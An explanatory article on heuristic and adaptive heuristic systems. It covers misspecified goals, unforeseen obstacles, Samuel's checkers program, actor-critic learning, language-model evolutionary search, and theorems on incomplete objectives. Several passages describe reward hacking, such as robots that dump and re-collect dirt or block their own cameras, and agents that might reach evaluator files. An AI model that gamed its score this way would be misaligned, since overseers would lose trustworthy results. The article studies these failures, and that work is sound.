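# Heuristic and adaptive heuristic systems: why they fail when the programmed goal is not the real objective

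## Heuristics, learning heuristics and two kinds of goal

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually finds a good action with little computation but does not guarantee one. A heuristic system is a program that chooses its actions by heuristics its designers fixed in advance. An adaptive heuristic system changes its heuristics, or the weight it gives each one, according to a score. The designers write that score to bring about something in the world, such as a clean floor or a parcel at the right address, and they must express this aim in a form a machine can compute. If they leave something out, the program can score very well while the floor stays dirty. A program with a score that leaves nothing out can also fail, because of something nobody thought of when they built it. People often confuse these two failures, although the remedy for one does not help with the other.

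### Rules of thumb and guaranteed answers

A woman has three errands on one long street. The baker is 100 metres east of her front door, the chemist 150 metres west, and the post office 400 metres east. She wants to walk as little as possible before she finishes the last errand. She could list all six possible orders and add up the distances. The shortest (chemist, baker, post office) is 700 metres. This procedure always finds the best answer because it checks every candidate, but the number of orders grows quickly. Ten errands have 3,628,800 possible orders, and fifteen have more than a trillion. Cleverer exact methods need less work, but for errands scattered over a town, that work also grows steeply as errands are added.

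Or she could always go to the nearest place she has not yet visited, which takes one glance per errand. On this street she would go to the baker, then the chemist, then the post office, and walk 900 metres. The extra 200 metres hardly matter. On many streets the rule gives the shortest walk, but she can't tell from the rule when it has given a bad one.

Animals use heuristics too. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how an ant measures a crack in a rock as a possible nest. The ant runs around on an irregular path for a fixed time, laying a scent trail, and leaves. It then returns, takes a different path, and judges the size of the space by how often it meets the old trail. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that heuristics not only save effort but can also help a mind cope with uncertainty better by ignoring some of its information than by trying to process everything.

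Whether a heuristic works depends on its surroundings. *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics* (Hommes, 2025) discusses the simplest forecasting rule, which is to expect the next price to equal the last one. If prices follow a random walk, no rule does better. In a market for a perishable crop, the same rule can fail badly, because growers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down. In one simulated market in the paper, prices end up swinging between high and low, and the forecast is wrong in a predictable direction every season. A forecast based on the average of all past prices settles down in the same market. A heuristic therefore relies on an assumption about where it will be used, even if nobody has stated that assumption.

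### Fixed rules and changing rules

A heuristic system can be tiny. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe one for a vacuum cleaner that operates in a world of two squares, A and B. The machine senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. The program has three rules: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if on A, go right; otherwise, if on B, go left. These rules stay the same however long the machine runs.

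An adaptive heuristic system is a heuristic system whose rules change in response to results. Hommes distinguishes two forms of this: adjusting the numbers inside a rule, and switching between rival rules according to how well each has done. A third form, having another program rewrite the rules, has recently become practical. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve a hand-coded program that plays Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One early version scored 387. It returned the ball reliably, but the ball got stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex added a rule that shifts the aim whenever a long stretch passes without points, and the score rose to 507. Further changes raised it to 864, the maximum. Weng calls the whole arrangement, including the rewriting, a "Heuristic System", but under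 the distinction above it is an adaptive heuristic system.

Game theorists use a similar phrase more narrowly. Sergiu Hart's *Adaptive Heuristics* (2005) applies it to simple rules of behaviour by which players improve their payoffs over time. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes one such rule, "regret-matching", in which a player switches to another strategy with a probability proportional to the regret for not having used it before.

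### The score and what it stands for

The programmed goal is the score, reward or test that designers build a system to satisfy. The real objective is what the designers or users wanted the system to achieve. The evaluator is the part of the set-up that computes the score.

An evaluator is often a few lines of code. In *The Vacuum World*, a teaching program that simulates a cleaning robot on a grid, the evaluator awards 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up and deducts one point per step, plus 1,000 if the robot does not return home. This code is separate from the robot's own program. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) stress that outside observers set the standard of success and that an agent can often do well without any explicit knowledge of it. The three-rule vacuum cleaner contains no mention of a goal. Its designers had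 one in mind when they picked the rules, but it had no influence after that. In an adaptive system, the score keeps changing the rules for as long as learning continues, so a mistake in the score can lead to behaviour that no designer chose.

A misspecified goal is a programmed goal that ranks some outcomes differently from the real objective. Researchers can study the difference by writing down both. In one test environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a simulated agent must get past a box to reach a target square. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the target. A separate performance function subtracts 5 points from the reward if the agent has left the box against a continuous wall, or 10 if it has left it in a corner, because nobody can undo those positions. An agent that pushes the box into a corner on its way to the target therefore gets a performance score exactly 10 points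 below its reward. Outside the laboratory, people usually have the real objective in mind but have not written it down.

A system can produce bad results even when its goal is right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where the process broke down. A designer may write an objective whose pursuit does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A designer may also write the correct objective and still get bad behaviour, because the system learned from too few or badly chosen examples or because its model of the world is too crude. In a common intermediate case, the designer could recognise a good result but cannot check often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few checks. One way to locate the fault is to consider what would happen if the system pursued its score perfectly. If the outcome would still be bad, the fault is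 in the goal; otherwise, it is in the pursuit.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on its programmed goal without achieving the real objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute this behaviour to how the task was described, not to a failure of the learning algorithm. Weng lists the same hazard for programs that write rules, because the rules come to exploit a test that is too narrow.

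### A cleaning robot paid by the gram

Russell and Norvig suggest the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible score for a cleaning robot. In a footnote they warn that "you often get what you ask for" and describe a clever agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning to clean up. Later teaching slides from the University of Minnesota give a simpler version, in which a robot with the score "suck up the most dirt" would do best by sucking up the dirt, dumping it, and sucking it up again.

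A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an office floor holds 300 grams of dirt in scattered patches, and the robot works for one hour and earns a point for every gram it sucks up. It collects 10 grams a minute when it drives from patch to patch. A robot that cleans as intended clears the floor in 30 minutes, earns 300 points, and has nothing left to collect for the rest of the hour.

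A second robot collects 100 grams in the first ten minutes. It then empties its bag in one spot and sucks the dirt up again, which takes five minutes because the dirt is in a heap. It does this ten times in the rest of the hour, earning 100 points each time, and finishes with 1,100. It never collects the other 200 grams.

The score could instead be the weight of the bag at the end of the hour, not the amount that passed through the nozzle, so that dirt dumped and sucked up again would count only once. The code of *The Vacuum World* does something similar. It counts the pieces of dirt inside the robot at the moment of scoring, so a piece that the robot drops and picks up again counts once. But weighing the bag would still reward a third robot that cleans the floor for half an hour and then spends the other half sucking 300 grams of soil out of the plant pots.

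| What the robot does (invented figures) | Grams sucked up | Grams in the bag at the end | Grams left on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans honestly, then stops | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Dumps and re-collects | 1,100 | 100 | 200 |
| Cleans, then empties the plant pots | 600 | 600 | 0 |

Ranking the robots by grams sucked up puts the dumping robot first, while ranking them by bag weight favors the plant robber. Dirt left on the floor is the best of the three measures, and it follows the Minnesota slides' advice to score the state of the room rather than the machine's activity. But it still cannot distinguish the robot that cleaned as intended from the one that ruined the plants. Amodei and colleagues explain that such failures recur because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. Designers can add a penalty for harming plants,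 but only if they anticipate that harm.

A designer might still reward the robot by the gram because dirt is easy to weigh. Russell and Norvig remark that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder. The source of the measurement also matters. Amodei and colleagues observe that if the evaluator relies on the robot's own camera, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can simply block its view.

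This problem would not affect the three-rule vacuum cleaner, because it cannot dump dirt and its score does not change its rules. A badly chosen score becomes dangerous when the machine can take some action that exploits it and some process, whether learning or a designer's adjustments, favours whatever scores well.

### The same robot and a shut door

Suppose the robot follows its original rules again, but the office is divided into two rooms with 150 grams of dirt in each. The designers assumed that the door between them would be open, but one evening somebody shuts it. The robot cleans the first room, room A, in 15 minutes. Its rule for when room A is clean is to go right, so it drives into the door. Room A is still clean and the robot is still in it, so the rule keeps applying, and the robot pushes against the door for the remaining 45 minutes.

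The robot ends the hour with 150 points and leaves 150 grams of dirt in the other room. Both the score and the result are poor, which is the clearest difference from dumping, where the score was high but the floor was filthy. A better measure would not help here, because the robot would keep pushing at the door under any of the three measures in the table. Opening the door, in turn, would not stop a robot that dumps its dirt.

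The robot has no way to register the door. Its representation (the features a system can register and the actions it can combine) consists of a location, a dirty-or-clean signal and four actions. It has no feature for "shut" and no action for turning a handle or calling a caretaker. The door is an unforeseen obstacle, a situation for which the designers provided no feature, rule or training case. Russell and Norvig give the example of the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle walks on and goes through the motions of plugging the hole without it. In the thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a robot programmed to shoot at anything blue meets a blue hologram. It shoots through the image repeatedly and leaves the grey projector untouched. Giving the robot a human-level understanding of projectors would not change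 its behaviour, because the code that controls its shooting does not use that understanding.

This is arguably not the machine's failure. Russell and Norvig say that we cannot blame an agent for ignoring what it could not perceive, or for not taking an action it does not have. But they also hold that a truly autonomous agent should succeed in a wide variety of environments, given enough time to adapt. In their view, the beetle fails because of a built-in assumption, and the remedy is to learn from experience. How far learning helps an adaptive system get past the shut door has to be tested, and probably depends on whether the way round uses actions the system already has.

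Goal misgeneralisation means learning to pursue something that matched the goal in training but departs from it elsewhere. Suppose the evaluator correctly measures clean floors, but in every training office the dirt lay near the doorways. The robot may learn to scrub doorways. In a new office, where people drop crumbs by the kettle, it will still scrub the doorways even though they are clean. This resembles both earlier failures, because the score was right, as it was with the shut door, and the robot moves around as capably as the one that dumped its dirt.

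It is seldom obvious whether a real incident was caused by a wrong goal or by another fault. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The article also gives Russell's view that designers can never list and correctly weigh every exception in a score. On that view, the car's goal was wrong because it put too little weight on keeping traffic moving. But perhaps the car had no feature that distinguished a bag from a dog, in which case changing the weights would not have helped. Researchers also differ on what counts as a specification error. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in the task specification, so they could fairly call the shut door a specification error. The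 narrower usage, in which only the score can be misspecified, makes it clearer to an engineer what to repair.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

A system can fail because its programmed goal is wrong, or because the goal is right but an obstacle nobody planned for blocks the way. A proof can settle what happens in either case, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. Case reports establish that a failure can happen, but they can't show how often, because people write up the striking ones. In an experiment, researchers can change the programmed goal and hold everything else fixed, or keep the goal and add an obstacle. This is the clearest way to tell the two failures apart, though usually in a small artificial world. Investigations of systems in use deal with real stakes and real users, but a wrong goal, a missing feature and a careless operator may all have contributed to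 the same accident.

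## How these systems pursue a programmed goal

A programmed goal is often too far off to guide the next step. If a checkers program's only score were win or lose, it would have no way to choose an opening move, because the result arrives dozens of moves later. Designers therefore add a second quantity that the program can compute immediately and that usually rises on the way to the goal, such as the number of pieces it is ahead. As a result, many systems contain both the goal the designers set and a stand-in that looks like a goal and guides each step. Designers since the 1950s have differed over whether the program may change the stand-in and over what connects it to the goal.

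### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. Its method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. GPS found the action in a table, filled in beforehand by a person, that paired each kind of difference with the relevant actions. If the present situation did not allow the action, GPS applied the same method to the smaller problem of making it possible.

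In a made-up delivery problem, a parcel is on a shelf in the depot, the van's tank is empty, and the goal is "parcel at 12 Mill Lane". The program compares the current situation with the goal and finds a difference of place. The table pairs "place" with "drive the van". Driving requires a parcel in the van and fuel in the tank, and neither condition holds, so the program has two smaller differences to remove. The table pairs the first with "load" and the second with "fill up". After those two actions, the van delivers the parcel. The program compares again, finds no difference, and stops.

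The goal is a description of an end state, and a person types in a new one for each problem. The solver was "general" because the same procedure would work on a quite different problem if someone supplied a new goal, new actions and a new table. Some later planners, such as STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute, didn't need the table. They used each action's listed effects to determine which differences it would remove, though people still supplied the list of actions.

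This kind of program doesn't change with experience, so it takes the same steps the thousandth time it solves the delivery problem as it did the first. It judges progress by the difference that remains between the current situation and the goal, which can mislead it. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a player often has to move a correctly placed tile out of the way to get the last few into place, so the number of misplaced tiles has to rise before it can fall. A program that accepted only moves that reduced this number would get stuck, even if its description of the finished puzzle was correct. The description of the goal can also be wrong. "Parcel at 12 Mill Lane" is true whether the parcel is in the hall or in the garden pond, so the program would stop in either case.

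### Samuel's checkers program

The checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM could not search every path through a game. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) estimates that this would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. The program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It could also improve this scoring method, which stood in for a full search.

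The score was a weighted sum. Each term compared the two sides on one feature of the board, such as mobility (how many moves a side has available), and a weight set how much that feature counted. With three terms and invented weights, the formula might be:

score = 32 × (piece advantage) + 4 × (mobility) + 2 × (control of the centre)

A position with equal pieces, a lead of three in mobility and a deficit of two in the centre would score 0 + 12 − 4 = 8.

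Because the opponent would try to keep it from reaching the highest-scoring position, the program worked backwards from the end of each line of play, assuming that it would choose the highest score at its own turns and the opponent would choose the lowest. The resulting score for the current position is called the "backed-up" score. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, continued while captures were pending, and always stopped at twenty moves.

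The actual object of checkers is to leave the opponent without a legal move. This was not in the formula. It can happen only once in a game, so the program tested for it separately and relied on the formula the rest of the time.

Samuel found early on that a score for winning positions does not by itself produce wins. One version of his program learned by rote, storing positions with their backed-up scores. Two kings against one is a winning position almost wherever the kings stand. Once the program had stored all of these positions as won, every available move led to another won position, and it had no basis for choosing a direct win over a slow one. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score a little each time it passed back through a move, so that near wins scored higher than distant ones and distant losses scored higher than near ones. He reports that several early attempts at learning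 failed because they lacked this "sense of direction". In the terms used here, the goal was misspecified, because Samuel wanted the program to finish games but the score rewarded it for reaching positions from which it could win.

### Learning from later estimates

In the version that adjusted its own formula, the program compared each score with the one it computed a turn later. Suppose the position above scored 8. The program moves, the opponent replies, and the program looks ahead from the new position and gets a backed-up score of 20. Samuel calls the difference, here +12, "delta". He assumed the later score was more reliable because it took in more of the game. On that assumption, the earlier score was too low, so mobility, which had raised it, should get more weight, and control of the centre, which had lowered it, should get less.

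The program made these changes indirectly, by keeping a running record of how well each term's sign had agreed with the sign of delta. It set the weights from these records, giving the largest weight to the term with the best record. If a term's record turned negative, the program reversed the term's sign, so a feature that Samuel had considered an asset could count as a liability.

The program could also change which terms its formula used. Samuel supplied 38 terms besides piece advantage, with 16 in the formula at a time and 22 in reserve. After every move, the program put a mark against the active term with the weakest record. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of the list replaced it. This happened every eight moves on average, so a rejected term got another chance after about 176 moves.

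### Why Samuel fixed one weight

Under this procedure, a formula does well if it agrees with its own later results, which it can do without helping the program win. Samuel acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where he imagines a program that keeps only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. That number is always 64, so delta is always zero. The program therefore never corrects the formula, and the formula gives it no basis for choosing between moves.

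The piece-advantage term prevents this. The program computed that term separately, always included it, and could not change its weight. Players capture pieces under the rules whatever else the formula contains, so a formula that includes piece advantage can't stay constant for a whole game. The program then gave the other terms more weight when they predicted captures.

The sign of the term mattered even more. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them. Samuel concluded that the experimenter has to fix this term because it is "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". He defended a similar view of where a machine's aims come from in a dispute with the mathematician Norbert Wiener the following year.

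But piece advantage is also a stand-in for winning, since a player can be a piece ahead and not know how to finish. After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, a spot on the board where the lone king is hard to trap. Samuel thought this kind of learning worked best when the consequences of a move came quickly. That probably explains why the program struggled with this ending, where the piece count does not change until the last moves.

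### What went wrong in self-play

The program also learned from the results of whole games, though only once per game. Samuel had little success with a single program that learned while playing both sides, so he split it into two players. Alpha changed its formula as it played, and Beta kept one formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game was cut off, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This was a crude way to move Alpha off a formula that no small change would improve, when a very different one might be much better.

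In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. At least twenty different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained that position with their signs reversed. Alpha lost five of the last seven games, yet by then people described it as "a better-than-average player". Its record against Beta was a poor measure of its skill because Beta kept receiving Alpha's improvements.

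Samuel traced the erratic learning to four causes:

- Alpha learned from its opponent's blunders. When Beta played badly, delta rose, and Alpha gave the credit to whatever features its own position happened to have. Samuel made the corrections smaller when delta was positive.
- New terms entered the formula too often and took over on very little evidence. He cut the rate from one every eight moves to one every 32.
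- The program ignored small values of delta, so the credit for a spectacular capture went to the position just before it and the quiet moves that had prepared it got none. He let the comparison stretch back over more moves until the change was large enough to count.
- One lucky win was enough for Beta to adopt Alpha's formula. He required a majority of wins.

With these changes, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel warns that the two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting new formulas during part of the second. He also says there were too few games to show that the learning was stable. The four repairs changed how the program assigned credit while pursuing its goal, but not the goal itself.

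The list of terms was a harder limit. Eight years later, Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that this form of learning had soon reached a plateau because the man-made list was inadequate. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they could not put their knowledge into words he could program. He listed five of the machine's most glaring defects and had made progress on all but one, its inability to generate new terms.

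The program was weaker than its reputation suggested. IBM's *Research News* described Robert Nealey, who played it in 1962, as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* disputes this, pointing out that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and that his tournament results never justified the claim. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his postal games against the program and drew one hurried game over the board. Samuel himself had claimed only that a machine could learn to play better than the person who programmed it, a 1959 claim that is easier to believe.

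### The adaptive heuristic critic

Samuel had to choose piece advantage by hand as the anchor for his program's estimates. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a learning system that used failure as the anchor instead. The system tries to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart one way or the other. The only outside evaluation it receives is a failure signal, sent when the pole tips past a critical angle or the cart hits the end of its track. The push that caused the failure may have come many steps earlier.

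One part of the system, the associative search element or actor, chooses the pushes. The other, the adaptive critic element or critic, estimates the likely outcome from the current state of the cart and pole, which gives the actor feedback at every step. Sutton calls this design the Adaptive Heuristic Critic in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). The critic corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one, and Sutton names Samuel's checkers program as the earliest and best-known use of this method.

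The critic's error at each step is:

error = reward + discount × (next estimate) − (current estimate)

The reward is the value the evaluator supplies at that step. The discount is a number a little below 1 that makes distant events count for less. In this illustration, the reward is 0 while the pole is up and −1 when it falls, the discount is 0.9, and the critic corrects its estimate by half of each error.

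Suppose the critic's estimate is −0.2 for an upright pole and −0.6 for a pole leaning right. The pole is upright, the actor pushes the cart left, and the pole begins to lean right. Nothing has failed yet, so the reward is 0:

error = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − (−0.2) = −0.34

The critic lowers its estimate for the upright pole by half of this error, from −0.2 to −0.37. The same error makes the actor less likely to push left from that position.

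Now the pole falls. The reward is −1, and because the attempt is over, the next estimate counts as 0. The error is −1 + 0 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the estimate for a pole leaning right drops from −0.6 to −0.8.

On a later attempt the pole leans right again, and this time the actor pushes the cart right, which brings the pole upright. The error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.37) + 0.8, or about +0.47, so the actor becomes more likely to make that push. The evaluator gave the push a reward of zero, so it was strengthened only because the critic's estimate improved, and that estimate had come from an earlier fall.

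The formula also illustrates the point of Samuel's footnote. If the failure signal is removed and every estimate is set to zero, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 at every step. The critic's estimates are then perfectly consistent, but it has learned nothing, like the program that counts squares. If the failure signal is restored, the same critic has an error of −1 the first time the pole falls.

An anchored critic can still serve the wrong goal. Under the numbers above, a fall on the next step counts as −1, while a fall ten steps after that counts as only about −0.35, so the system does best by putting off the fall for as long as possible. If a programmer typed +1 by mistake, the system would do best by dropping the pole at once, and with practice it would learn to drop it faster. The system also gets the same reward whether the pole stands almost still or swings wildly just inside the limits.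 If the designers had wanted to balance a cup of coffee on top, training on this signal would not teach the system to keep the cup steady.

### Evolving rules and programs

Samuel's program could reweight and swap its terms, but it could not write a new one, as evolutionary search can. Evolutionary search starts with one or more candidate programs, makes altered copies, runs each copy, has an evaluator score the results, keeps the better ones, and repeats. John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) is a standard early reference for the method. In the method's classic form, the search alters programs at random, by changing an instruction or swapping pieces of code between two parents.

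In the earlier example of a street with three errands, the chemist is 150 metres west of home, the baker is 100 metres east, and the post office is 400 metres east. Each candidate is a rule for choosing where to go next, and the evaluator returns the length of the walk, so lower scores are better. The starting rule, "go to the nearest place", scores 900. One altered copy, "go to the farthest place", scores 1,200, and the search discards it. Another, "go to the nearer end of the street, then walk to the other end", scores 700, and the search keeps it as a parent for the next round.

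Suppose another copy reads "go to the west end, then walk east". It also scores 700, so the evaluator cannot rank it below the "nearer end" rule. On a mirror image of the street, with the post office 400 metres to the west, the "nearer end" rule still gives a walk of 700 metres, but the "west end" rule gives 950. If the woman wants a rule for streets in general, testing on only one street misspecifies the goal.

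This design does not need a proxy for judging intermediate steps, because every candidate runs to the end before the evaluator scores it. Each score therefore requires a complete run. The test cases are now the proxy, since they represent all the situations in which someone will later use the program.

### Language models as the source of variation

Most random changes to a program break it. A large language model trained to write code can propose changes that are more likely to run and make sense. *CodeEvolve* (2025) names FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics, both published in 2024, as pioneers of combining language models with evolutionary search. The best-known successor is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

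*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data on Google's chips. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator. The system draws earlier programs from a database and passes them to language models, which write modified versions. It compiles these, and evaluators score and rank them. Only programs that are both correct and highly ranked go into the database. Without the correctness check, a program that instantly returned a wrong answer would beat every correct program on speed.

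Like Samuel's Alpha, such a search can get stuck on a decent solution that no small change improves. AlphaEvolve's remedy is less drastic than setting the heaviest weight to zero. It can keep several populations that develop separately, called islands, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. Both methods are meant to keep unusual approaches in the search long enough to be improved.

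The collection of programs adapts, but the language model does not learn from the task. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the whole process uses an already trained model, whereas methods such as TTT-Discover adjust the model's weights to the problem.

The problem in that paper is to fill a grid with as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern. For example, if no two rows and two columns may have ones at all four of their crossings, a three-by-three grid can hold at most six ones. The problem suits the method very well because a computer can count the ones and check for the pattern exactly. The programmed goal therefore almost coincides with the real objective, which is true of few tasks outside mathematics.

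The evolved programs can themselves be heuristic systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems, mostly in what it calls "search mode". In this mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for a mathematical object, rather than evolving the object directly, and the evaluator runs that program within a fixed time limit. Calling the language model takes a lot of compute, but a search program it has written can test a great many candidates with little. An adaptive system therefore writes the rules of thumb for a fixed one, much as Codex did for Weng's Breakout player.

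Many similar systems have followed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites at least eight from 2025 and early 2026, three of which write kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The systems differ mainly in how they produce variations. *CodeEvolve*, for example, shows the model other successful programs as inspiration, has it rewrite its own prompts, and spreads the work over several language models.

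The newest designs also let the model direct the search. In AlphaEvolve, people wrote the loop that selects which program to change next, and the model only writes the change. *AgentDiscover* (2026) removes most of that loop. A coding agent chooses what to try, and a separate verifier still supplies the score. The system periodically clears the agent's working memory, which saves money and helps it find new ideas. The paper also describes other systems that adapt a model's prompts or supporting code without changing its weights.

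Keeping that verifier separate is harder when the agent can run its own programs. A fixed loop passes the evaluator a candidate and gets back a number, but an agent that designs and runs experiments might find the evaluator's files, or learn more from repeated queries than the designers intended. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses such agents and publishes "evaluation-access audits" along with its code and run records, presumably so that others can check whether this happened. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own heuristics, did not keep its scores separate from those heuristics.

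Since the 1950s, the adaptive part of these systems has grown from nothing to almost the entire search, while people still decide what counts as success.

| Design | What people fix | What adapts | What supplies the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | The goal, the actions, and the table linking differences to actions | Nothing | A comparison of the present state with the goal |
| Samuel's checkers program (formula-learning version) | The rules of play, the list of terms, and the sign and weight of piece advantage | The other weights, and which 16 terms are in use | The program's own later estimates, anchored by piece advantage, plus the result of each game against Beta |
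| Adaptive heuristic critic | The possible pushes, the limits that count as failure, and the discount | The critic's estimates and the actor's choice of pushes | The failure signal, which the critic spreads over earlier steps |
| AlphaEvolve | The language model, the search loop and the evaluator | The collection of programs | The evaluator's code |
| *AgentDiscover* | The task and the verifier | The programs, and the agent's choice of what to try next | The verifier |

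## What theory proves about goals that leave something out

Suppose a robot has 100 minutes a day to divide between cleaning an office and watering the plants. It cleans for x minutes and waters for y. Both jobs have diminishing returns, so the real objective, in made-up units, is √x + √y. The designers forgot the plants, so the programmed goal counts only x.

The robot starts with 20 minutes of cleaning and 80 of watering. It raises its score step by step, by moving minutes from watering to cleaning.

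| Minutes of cleaning (x) | Minutes of watering (y) | Programmed goal | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The first thirty minutes that the robot moves from watering to cleaning raise the real value. At the start, an extra minute of cleaning adds about 0.11 to the real value, and the lost minute of watering takes away about 0.06. At the last step, the extra minute of cleaning adds only 0.05, and losing the only remaining minute of watering takes away 1. The score rises by one point in both cases, so the robot has no reason to stop at 50. A designer who checked only the early results would have seen the score and the real value rise together.

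### Incomplete goals under a resource limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They model the world as a list of attributes that people care about, and the real objective rises with each one. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The programmed goal rises with every attribute it includes but omits at least one. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually reaches the highest score the resource limit allows.

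If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the score omits ends at its minimum. In the office, for example, watering ends at zero. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on something the score includes, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster. If the robot had started with no cleaning and 100 minutes of watering, the real value would have been 10 at the beginning and 10 at the end. To guarantee serious harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions:

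- For any level of real value, the possible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, full optimisation will bring real value to or below any given level, however low, if the floor is low enough. Conversely, if the first condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete goal to the limit while real value keeps returning above a fixed level.

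The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. If the real value in the office were simply x + y, the robot could spend every minute cleaning and the total would stay at 100, so leaving the plants out of its goal would do no harm. The theorem therefore matters most where people cannot make up for the loss of one thing with more of another. That is probably true of most things people care about, but it is an assumption about their values that cannot be proved.

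Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the real value is the sum of these four. Because users have limited attention, the sum of the four squares cannot exceed 100. The best ranking sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the score adds up only revenue and engagement, maximising it puts those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being. As it optimises the score, the real value rises, levels off, and then falls below where it began. The same happened with every pair of attributes they put in the score.

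One way to avoid the harm in this model is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. The office robot could then clean for longer only if it had spare minutes. This is hard in practice because the robot would have to protect things that nobody listed.

The other is for a person to keep revising the score. At each revision, the score should count the attributes where a little more resource does the most good at that moment. In the office, cleaning was such an attribute until x reached 50, so the faulty score did no harm before then. The guarantee holds only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

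### When two rewards can rank behaviours in opposite orders

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any improvement in the score, even a small one short of full optimisation, could make the real result worse. They compared two reward functions, one representing the programmed goal and the other the real objective. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

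Let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under the first reward function and J₂(π) its value under the second. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie under either reward function does not count as a reversal.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the programmed goal gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 even though it is worth 2 to the owner. This pair of goals is hackable. If the programmed goal gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. Some of the eight possible combinations of rooms tie, but none scores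 higher than another on the programmed goal while being worth less to the owner.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. On average this scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the goal that omits the kitchen is now hackable too.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. It covers any environment with a finite number of states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The set of policies must contain an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all the policies that differ from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same value, or the two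 are equivalent, meaning they rank the policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception, but the theorem allows both.

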